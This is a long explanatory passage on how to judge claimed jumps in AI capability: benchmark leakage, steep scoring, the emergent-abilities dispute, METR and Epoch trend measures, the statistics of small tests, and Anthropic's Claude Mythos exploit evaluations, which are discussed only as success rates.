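When a test becomes famous, developers can train their models for it. The blog kuber.studio argues that a company has about eight weeks between releases to prepare for prompts that never change, such as the pelican and the Minecraft game, and that it would be foolish not to, given how well a good result promotes a launch. Prompts and answers posted online can also end up in training data unintentionally.

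This would create a jump if the old model came out before the prompt became famous and the new one came out afterwards. The new model would do far better on the prompt, but perhaps no better on similar requests that nobody had posted.

Singh and colleagues measured how much training for a particular test can help. Companies with models on Chatbot Arena can collect the prompts users send to those models, and OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. The researchers trained a model on mixtures of Arena conversations and other examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the Arena share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the gain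 might not carry over to votes by real users. But ArenaHard resembles other small, fixed tests more closely than those votes do.

The evidence that companies train for informal prompts is much weaker. kuber.studio argues more broadly that public tests leak into training, and cites Inkling Small, which scored within a point of a sister model more than three times its size on an index of public benchmarks. A good small model could get that score without having trained on the tests. Castillo's experiment, described earlier, found no sign of special training for the pelican.

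The dental developer can run a similar check with less work. If a new model does very well on a famous prompt, she can change the animal or the rules of the game and give the altered prompt to both models. If the improvement reflects general ability, most of it should remain after the change.

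## Why can steady progress look like a sudden jump?

Suppose the dental developer has avoided every problem described so far. Her checker works correctly, each model gets one attempt per job, and she chose her twelve jobs before either model came out. Her scores could still jump between two releases even if the models' ability rose at a constant rate, because equal gains in ability rarely produce equal gains in score.

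### Items of similar difficulty

Test designers often put models and items on one scale. A model of ability θ then solves an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. Suppose a is 3 and each new release adds one unit of ability. The scores then depend on how widely the items are spread:

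| Ability | Score if every item has difficulty 0 | Score if difficulties run evenly from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 30% |
| −1 | 5% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 70% |

When AI ability rises from one unit below the difficulty of the narrow test's items to one unit above it, the score rises from 5% to 95% on the narrow test but by only 20 points on the wide one. Someone with only the narrow test would conclude that AI could barely do these tasks, then suddenly could, and then stopped improving.

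Most of the developer's jobs took her an afternoon, so they may well be similarly difficult. With a slope of 3, the rise from one completed job to nine corresponds to about 1.2 units of ability. On the wide test, the same gain in ability would have added about 12 points instead of 67.

Steep tests are common, partly because people want tests that separate the models they have. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a benchmark covering a narrow range of difficulty turns slight improvements into big gains in score, and that designers aim their tests at current and near-future models. A developer who collects jobs that the last model almost managed does the same thing.

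### Tasks that need every step right

Long tasks can produce a steep rise in scores even when their difficulty varies. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right with probability s, it completes the task with probability s^20.

| Success per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
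| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

If a task has 20 steps and every step must be correct, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 97% lifts its completion rate from 12% to 54%. A checker that gave credit for each correct step would show a gain of 7 points. The calculated completion rates assume that mistakes are independent and that the model never repairs one. Agents that test their own work can fix some mistakes, so real completion rates don't match these figures exactly.

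The rise to 54% is real for someone who needs the whole task done, but it is misleading as a measure of how much the model's underlying skill has changed, or as a guide to how much the next model will improve. Going from 90% to 97% accuracy cuts the error rate by 70%. If the next model cuts it by another 70%, the completion rate rises by 29 points, not 42. The same proportional cut one release earlier, from a 33% error rate to 10%, would have raised the completion rate from almost zero to 12%. With equal proportional cuts in error across the three releases, progress would appear to start slowly, jump, and then slow down.

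### Skipped releases

Someone who tests models infrequently sees several small gains at once. The leading scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose about seven points a month, so someone who checked every six months would have seen rises of about 42 points. The developer's comparison skipped a year and a half of releases. She can often fill such a gap later by testing the models she missed, since companies usually keep older models available for a while. Running three of them on twelve jobs takes an afternoon at most.

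Skipping releases also makes a steep test look steeper. In the first table, a tester who missed the middle release would see the score on the narrow test jump from 5% to 95%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this a few years ago, when they were studying what happens as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3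 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected its design was to blame, but PaLM, a larger model with a similar design, later succeeded.

The finding mattered for safety as well as forecasting. If abilities appear without warning, a larger model might gain a dangerous one even though tests of earlier models showed no sign of it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring had created most of the jumps. They used the formula for long tasks, with tokens in place of steps. If a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises much more sharply. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, the share of completely correct answers jumped, while the number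 of token changes needed to correct each answer fell smoothly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that small models that had seemed unable to solve certain arithmetic problems got some right when tested on more of them. The original tests had too few questions to detect such rare successes.

Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual gains, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold. A model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. On a two-option question, raising the probability of the correct option from 48% to 52% changes the mark from 0 to 1. When they rescored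 LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. Exact matching and multiple-choice marking accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests.

Sparse data also contributed to the apparent jump. OpenAI offered only four sizes of GPT-3 at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. As with skipped releases, nobody could see what happened between those two sizes.

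The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. On six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues also measured a continuous quantity, the probability that models gave to the right answers, and found that it improved at sizes where the scores were still flat. The groups disagree about which measurement counts as the ability. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the new work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One good reason for their doubt is that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs correct sums cares about the measure that rises steeply. Lewis's examples show that the success rate that matters depends on the use. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that counts, while in scientific discovery any success rate above zero might be transformative.

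A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. In some experiments, models that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one with the skill and one without, even though the average over many models rises gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of one small model, including its vocabulary and the length of its words, changed abruptly at the same point. It's unclear how far this result applies to frontier systems.

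*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a real jump should still appear under another scoring rule, under another prompt, and when the tester separates easy items from hard ones. Mixing easy and hard items can create a threshold that neither group has. The developer could try another scoring rule by counting how many of each job's tests pass, instead of recording only whether all of them do. If the old model's failed solutions already passed most of their tests, the new model probably needed only a small improvement to pass the rest.

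### When the setup changes and the model doesn't

A jump can also come from the prompt, tools or computing budget used with the model, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. An older example shows that such a change can matter more than a new release. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic's test gave Claude Sonnet 3.6 a score of 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, a score of 0.24, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's test. Anyone who compared 0.21 with 0.51 without noticing that both scores were for the same model would have seen a jump in ability. Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable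 with METR's.

Meta had an even larger gap on some cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with better prompting and tools, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had used its low scores to rule out dangerous cyber abilities. Stein-Perlman thinks the model did lack them, but the scores couldn't support that conclusion. A poor setup can hide ability for several releases, and whoever finally improves the setup is likely to credit the newest model for the higher score.

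Changing the test setup can make a comparison unfair even when every model gets the same change. When METR moved its tests to different software, it reran five models under both systems. On its main measure, the length of task a model can do, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led o3 by 30% in the old software and by 110% in the new. The uncertainty on each figure was wide, but o3 did significantly worse in the new software, so some of the change in the gap was probably real.

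### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's o3 had disputed scores on both ARC-AGI and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used stronger software around the model or more computing power. OpenAI's figure was also for an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's was for a later set of 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the preview. Chance can't easily explain a 15-point gap on sets that large, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each of the other causes contributed.

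An improvement from 2% to 10% would still have been impressive, though it is only about a third of the rise OpenAI announced. GPT-6 Astra has since surpassed both results, scoring 98% on the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added after the o3 announcement.

### Testing for a break in the trend

To show that a new model broke from earlier progress, an evaluator has to compare its score with a forecast based only on earlier models. This requires scores from many models on a common scale and a range for how far a new model's score could normally differ from the forecast.

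Suppose eight models came out at equal intervals and their scores on some index lie along a straight line, with a typical scatter of 2 points around it. The 95% prediction interval for the ninth model is the forecast plus or minus

2.45 × 2 × √(1 + 1/8 + 4.5² / 42) = 6.2 points

The 2.45 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for the small number of models. The last term under the root accounts for extending the line beyond the data. A ninth model that scores 6 points above the line is three times the usual distance from it but still falls inside the interval. With twenty earlier models and the same scatter, the interval shrinks to 4.6 points, and a 6-point excess would be surprising. About one ordinary release in twenty will land outside the interval by chance. If the next few models return to the old line, the outlier was probably a fluke.

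The make-up of the data can also change a trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from company revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth for the frontier companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in 2026, largely because Anthropic became a bigger share of the total. A chart of the best available model could accelerate similarly, just because a faster-improving company had taken the lead.

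#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The common scale is the hardest part, because old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the pooled index mentioned at the start, handles this with nearly the same logistic formula as before:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to a large table of scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if enough other models link them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The method also corrects for slope, so a large rise in score on a steep benchmark counts as a modest gain in capability.

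The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale. On the current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, which is 20 points below GPT-5. The two models came out about 14 months apart, so the index rose by roughly 1.5 points a month between them. At that pace, GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol represents a little under three months of progress.

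Lewis's deeper objection is that the size of each gain depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. He concedes that this would change the broad picture very little. He is more worried that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. If new benchmarks change in character at the same time as the models, the index can separate the two changes only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, and he doubts that they do.

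#### METR's time horizon

METR uses a different scale, based on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) had skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks and recorded how long the successful people took. They then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's success rate against that time. The agent's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at 50% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually works much faster than the person.

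That 50% hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which can make an ordinary release look historic. Each doubling adds as many hours as all previous progress. Lewis remarks that, if hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than the entire advance up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic chart, that step is slightly more than one doubling. Evaluators should therefore use a logarithmic scale when looking for a break in the trend.

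METR's time-horizon measure has become least reliable for the strongest models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January 2026 version had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In a March analysis, METR (2026) also notes that the tasks come from about 80 families, so they amount to fewer than 228 independent items. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

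Changing the tasks can also look like progress. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the original version and 214 minutes on the January version, a 55% rise for the same model. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, as estimated on the new version, and at that rate a 55% rise would take nearly three months. The estimate on the original version was 165 days for the same period. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

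In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A 20% lead amounts to about five weeks of progress at the recent pace. METR also reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks, so a break in one field needn't appear in another.

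Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The exponential trend continued for some abilities. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

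#### Evidence of a real acceleration

Tests of this kind have found a real change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and one based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Using only the early data, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity. They checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

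A single straight line from 2023 onward gave poor predictions on three of the four measures. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. The reasoning models started at a higher level (a step change) and then improved two to three times as fast (a change of slope). This is consistent with the judgement that o3, an early reasoning model, made a real jump on ARC-AGI in December 2024.

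A single straight line best predicted the results on WeirdML. That test gives models five tries at submitting code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training may not have targeted. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results. Lewis suspects that the Capabilities Index and the time horizon may agree because they share a flaw, in which case they confirm each other less than they seem to.

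For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks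 than its competitors' are.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes an unchanged pace, but the range across methods comes close to including it, so the case for a doubling depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions and said much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after reading the assessment.

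The internal data also changed the picture of Anthropic's progress. Like an infrequent tester, the public had seen only some of the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He argues that this explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included, and that the pace itself has increased.

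If the pace has nearly doubled, a new model can look exceptional or ordinary depending on which earlier data the forecast uses. For example, a model released in October 2026 that lies exactly on Anthropic's faster line would be about eleven months ahead of a forecast based on the 2024 and 2025 models, but on schedule if the forecast also included the past year's data.

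## When does a small test justify a strong claim?

Most of the problems described so far affect claims about rates and trends. A single test item can still prove that a model has solved a problem at least once, provided the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

### One success

In December 2026 Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, and a linear operator is a kind of rule for moving its points. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. (The precise version concerns separable complex spaces and closed subspaces, and excludes the zero subspace and the whole space.) A single operator that doesn't do this is enough to make the answer no, and an unreleased Claude model found one. The paper is five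 pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026).

Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean. Proof checkers very rarely accept an invalid proof, but someone can give them the wrong statement to check. An easy mistake here would have been to state the problem for Banach spaces, a broader class for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three separate checkers. The proof passed all three, and the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces.

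The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in a similar way. The conjecture was that any polynomial map with a certain property can be reversed by another polynomial map. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional map that has the property but can't be reversed.

Neither counterexample shows how often a model succeeds at such problems. The same five pages could have come from a model that solves half of the famous problems it tries, or one in a thousand. A mathematician deciding whether to spend her computing budget on her own problem needs to know that rate.

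### Forty-nine out of fifty

A small test can support a strong claim about a success rate if the score is close to 0% or 100%. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 89% to nearly 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would solve at least 49 only about once in 5,000 such tests.

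DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, solved 27. Its interval, 39% to 68%, is nearly three times as wide as GPT-6 Astra's, but the test still clearly separates the two models. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that DeepSeek's model did and 22 more. If they were equally good, the chance of all 22 differences going the same way would be about one in two million. The test can't separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46. All three differences between them favor GPT-6 Astra, which gives a p-value of 0.25.

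Because the problems were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers asked for numerical answers that are almost impossible to guess. They wanted the hardest problems experts could supply, but they didn't reject any for being solvable by AI, which avoids the bias of a test made from one model's failures.

Unpublished problems can still be close to published work. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. An agent had to understand the original and adapt it, much as a new graduate student might. Even without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 problems, which suggests it had memorised a lot of the literature. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their own solutions, so Chandra and colleagues couldn't rule out leaks.

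The experts' answer key contained more errors than GPT-6 Astra's final answers. The researchers initially marked the agent wrong on several problems it had answered correctly. When the experts re-examined those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and each corrected answer matched the agent's. A very capable model can therefore lose more points because of errors in the answer key than because of its own mistakes.

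The paper describes this recheck only for answers marked wrong, so the recheck could raise the score but not lower it. A wrong answer that matched an error in the answer key would have gone unnoticed. Such a match is unlikely when the numbers are this hard to guess, unless an expert had used an AI tool that made the same mistake.

The 89% lower limit applies to well-defined calculations with known methods. It doesn't cover choosing a worthwhile question or changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, which Chandra and colleagues think current agents do poorly. The true uncertainty is also a little wider than the interval, because some problems were linked. GLM 5.3, another model with downloadable weights, made a sign error early in one linked set that carried into the later answers. This was the main reason it scored lower with the web (21) than without it (26).

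### Three hundred and seventy-two out of 4,000

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI reported a cost of less than $2,000 per problem but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour was right and failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent up to about $100,000 for each solution.

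For its October release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the total was about 4,000, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

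That is a remarkable rate for open research problems, but it applies only to the problems on OpenAI's list. The rate would probably have been lower with more famous problems and higher with more obscure ones. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, and a different choice of problems could easily account for much of the gap between the two rates.

The 9% also includes results that took different amounts of computing. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. One of the most important was a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. It did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing. OpenAI said the average result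 took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If failed attempts took as long, the model used about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Even if each withdrawal removed a whole problem from the count, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

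Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that "we know nothing about the failure rate". The figure of 4,000 largely addresses this objection. His complaint that OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure is stronger, since the company published the prompts for only ten results. He also asked whether the ability extends beyond mathematics, a field where a computer can check the work. A success rate on mathematics problems can't show whether it does, however many problems the company tried.

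### Nine out of twelve, fixed in advance or selected

A reader who sees the dental developer's score of nine out of twelve has to decide how much to change her mind. Suppose she is weighing two possibilities. Ordinary progress would give a model that solves 40% of such jobs, and a step change would give one that solves 75%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one possibility divided by its probability under the other:

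(0.75^9 × 0.25^3) / (0.40^9 × 0.60^3) = 20.7

The result is about 20.7 times as likely if there was a step change as if there wasn't. A reader who had put the chance of a step change at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by 20.7 and get about 5.2 to 1, or an 84% chance.

This is the right calculation if the developer fixed the jobs, the checker and the number of attempts in advance, and would have posted any score. Now suppose that 100 developers each tried twelve jobs of their own, and only those who scored nine or more posted. A reader who hears of one such post learns only that at least one developer in a hundred did that well. At a true rate of 75%, this is practically certain. At 40%, each developer has about a 1.5% chance, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

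1 − (1 − 0.0153)^100 = 79%

The likelihood ratio is now 1 / 0.79, or about 1.3, which raises the reader's probability of a step change from 20% to only 24%. A post that reports exactly nine is even slight evidence against a step change, because at a true rate of 75% most of the posts would report ten or more.

The ratio also depends on which possibilities the reader compares. If ordinary progress would have given a success rate of 60%, nine successes out of twelve favour a rate of 75% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, even when the developer set everything in advance.

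A single item can be as informative as the developer's twelve if people disagree enough beforehand about whether the model will solve it. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel publicly challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his former field, and Claude met the challenge about a month later with a long calculation in particle theory. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a computationally heavy task because nobody knows how hard a new mathematical idea is to find until someone finds it. Some well-informed people had told him that models like Claude would never do impressive work in physics. If a sceptic gave Claude a 2% chance of success and an optimist gave it 40%, its success favours the optimist's view by a likelihood ratio of 20, about the same as a score of nine out of twelve.

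Outside experts can also choose the items, as they did for First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains OpenAI's attempts at all ten first-round problems. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company had been confident about one of these attempts but later accepted that it was wrong. OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine its reasoning, so its score of five out of ten reflects some human help. Setting the problems in advance prevented OpenAI from selecting them but left the test setup open.

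### The cost of waiting

A larger study takes longer, and the models may change before it is finished. Chandra and colleagues published their results in October 2026, about a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra. If they had used 500 physics problems instead of 50, they might still have been collecting them when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November.

Small tests are most useful as an early warning when previous models could hardly do a task at all. If their success rate was 1%, a new model that was no better would solve three or more items out of ten only about once in 9,000 tests. Three successes are therefore strong evidence of a change, although the exact 95% interval for the new success rate is very wide, at 7% to 65%. The evidence is much weaker if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. If it accepts 5% of them, a model that is no better will pass at least three items about once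 in 54 tests, so someone should read the three answers before raising an alarm.

Weak evidence can also justify a second test when it doesn't justify the claim. Suppose the dental chain's security manager reads a post claiming that a new model can break into booking systems like hers. A proper test would cost $5,000 and let her prevent a break-in that would otherwise cost $200,000. Even if she doubts the claim, the test is worth paying for if the chance that it is true and that a break-in would follow is above 2.5%.

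This reasoning can be abused, because a large enough imagined loss would justify following up any rumour. At a 2.5% chance, 39 follow-ups in 40 would find nothing, and people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. The manager can reduce both problems by starting with a few fresh items, since lucky results rarely repeat on a second test.

### Small tests of failure

Small tests can mislead AI skeptics in the same ways. If a chatbot answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time and 10,000 people ask it, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer. If they all posted screenshots, that would be enough to convince many readers that the model can't answer the question. A faulty checker can have the same effect, as it did when Apple's researchers gave models impossible river-crossing puzzles and counted the failures against them.

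A claim that no model can do something is especially hard to support with a small test. One success refutes it, and ten straight failures don't rule out a success rate of 31%.

The test setup can also cause a failure. In the run with web access, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer to one physics problem because it repeatedly hit its output limit, but it solved the same problem in the run without the web. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra rejected two other problems as impossible, but it solved both in the run with the web.

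In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. The attempt failed, so a tester would have recorded zero out of one. But during the attempt, the model raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude was sceptical of this result at first and reached it only after some encouraging prompts, so a tester who stopped at the first reply would have missed it. The 199-page proof in OpenAI's October release then showed that a quarter of the region where the hypothesis could fail contains no zeros.

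A few failures can be strong evidence against a claim of reliability. Suppose a company says its booking agent makes one mistake in 1,000 bookings, and the dental developer finds two mistakes in 20. If the company were right, she would see two or more mistakes in only about one in 5,000 such tests. She can reject the company's figure, unless she chose those 20 bookings because something already looked wrong with them.

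## Was the step change claimed for Claude Mythos real?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public because it was too good at attacking software. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own code before other companies built similar models. Anthropic called the model a "step-change" over earlier ones, and people in computer security argued about this claim for months.

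Anthropic claimed a jump both in finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and in building exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). The evidence for a jump in building exploits turned out to be much stronger than the evidence for a jump in finding vulnerabilities.

### 181 exploits from a handful of flaws

The best-known numbers come from tests on Firefox. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells its models and gains from a reputation for having the strongest one.

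The system card, the safety document published with the model, gives the number of distinct flaws behind those exploits. Anthropic took 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of Firefox and had the new model make five attempts at an exploit from each, 250 in all. To pass, the model had to copy a secret that ordinary JavaScript can't reach, which is hard to fake. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone would not have worked against someone using Firefox normally.

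Claude Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, but almost every success used the same two flaws. It could pick any flaw it found promising, whichever crash it started from, so the score does not represent a 72% success rate across 50 separate problems. In total it exploited four distinct flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited one. Most of the 181 successes were repeats, and in any test, repeated successes on the same few items add little evidence about other items.

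Anthropic also ran the test with those two flaws removed. The system card gives the results as charts, and a web page called *Firefox 147* transcribes them:

| Version of the test | Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | Full exploit | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| All flaws | Full or partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Top two removed | Full exploit | About 0% | 4.4% |
| Top two removed | Full or partial control | 7.6% | 85.2% |

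Removing the two flaws shrinks the gap in full exploits from about 72 points to about 4, but widens the gap from 69 points to 78 if partial control also counts. Mythos Preview nearly always made some progress where Opus 4.6 rarely did, but it seldom achieved a full exploit without one of the two flaws. This is limited comfort to defenders, because an attacker needs only one way in and the model was good at spotting the best one. Still, the 181 did not mean that Mythos Preview could exploit most Firefox flaws.

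Anthropic built this test from flaws it already knew Opus 4.6 could hardly exploit. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the jump, though, because Opus 4.6 was tested again in the reduced version and produced no full exploits.

A less famous internal test is more convincing. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control, on ten separate targets, which is still a tiny fraction of the 7,000. If the two models were equally good, all ten differences would favor the same model only about once in 500 tests.

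### One old flaw and "thousands" more

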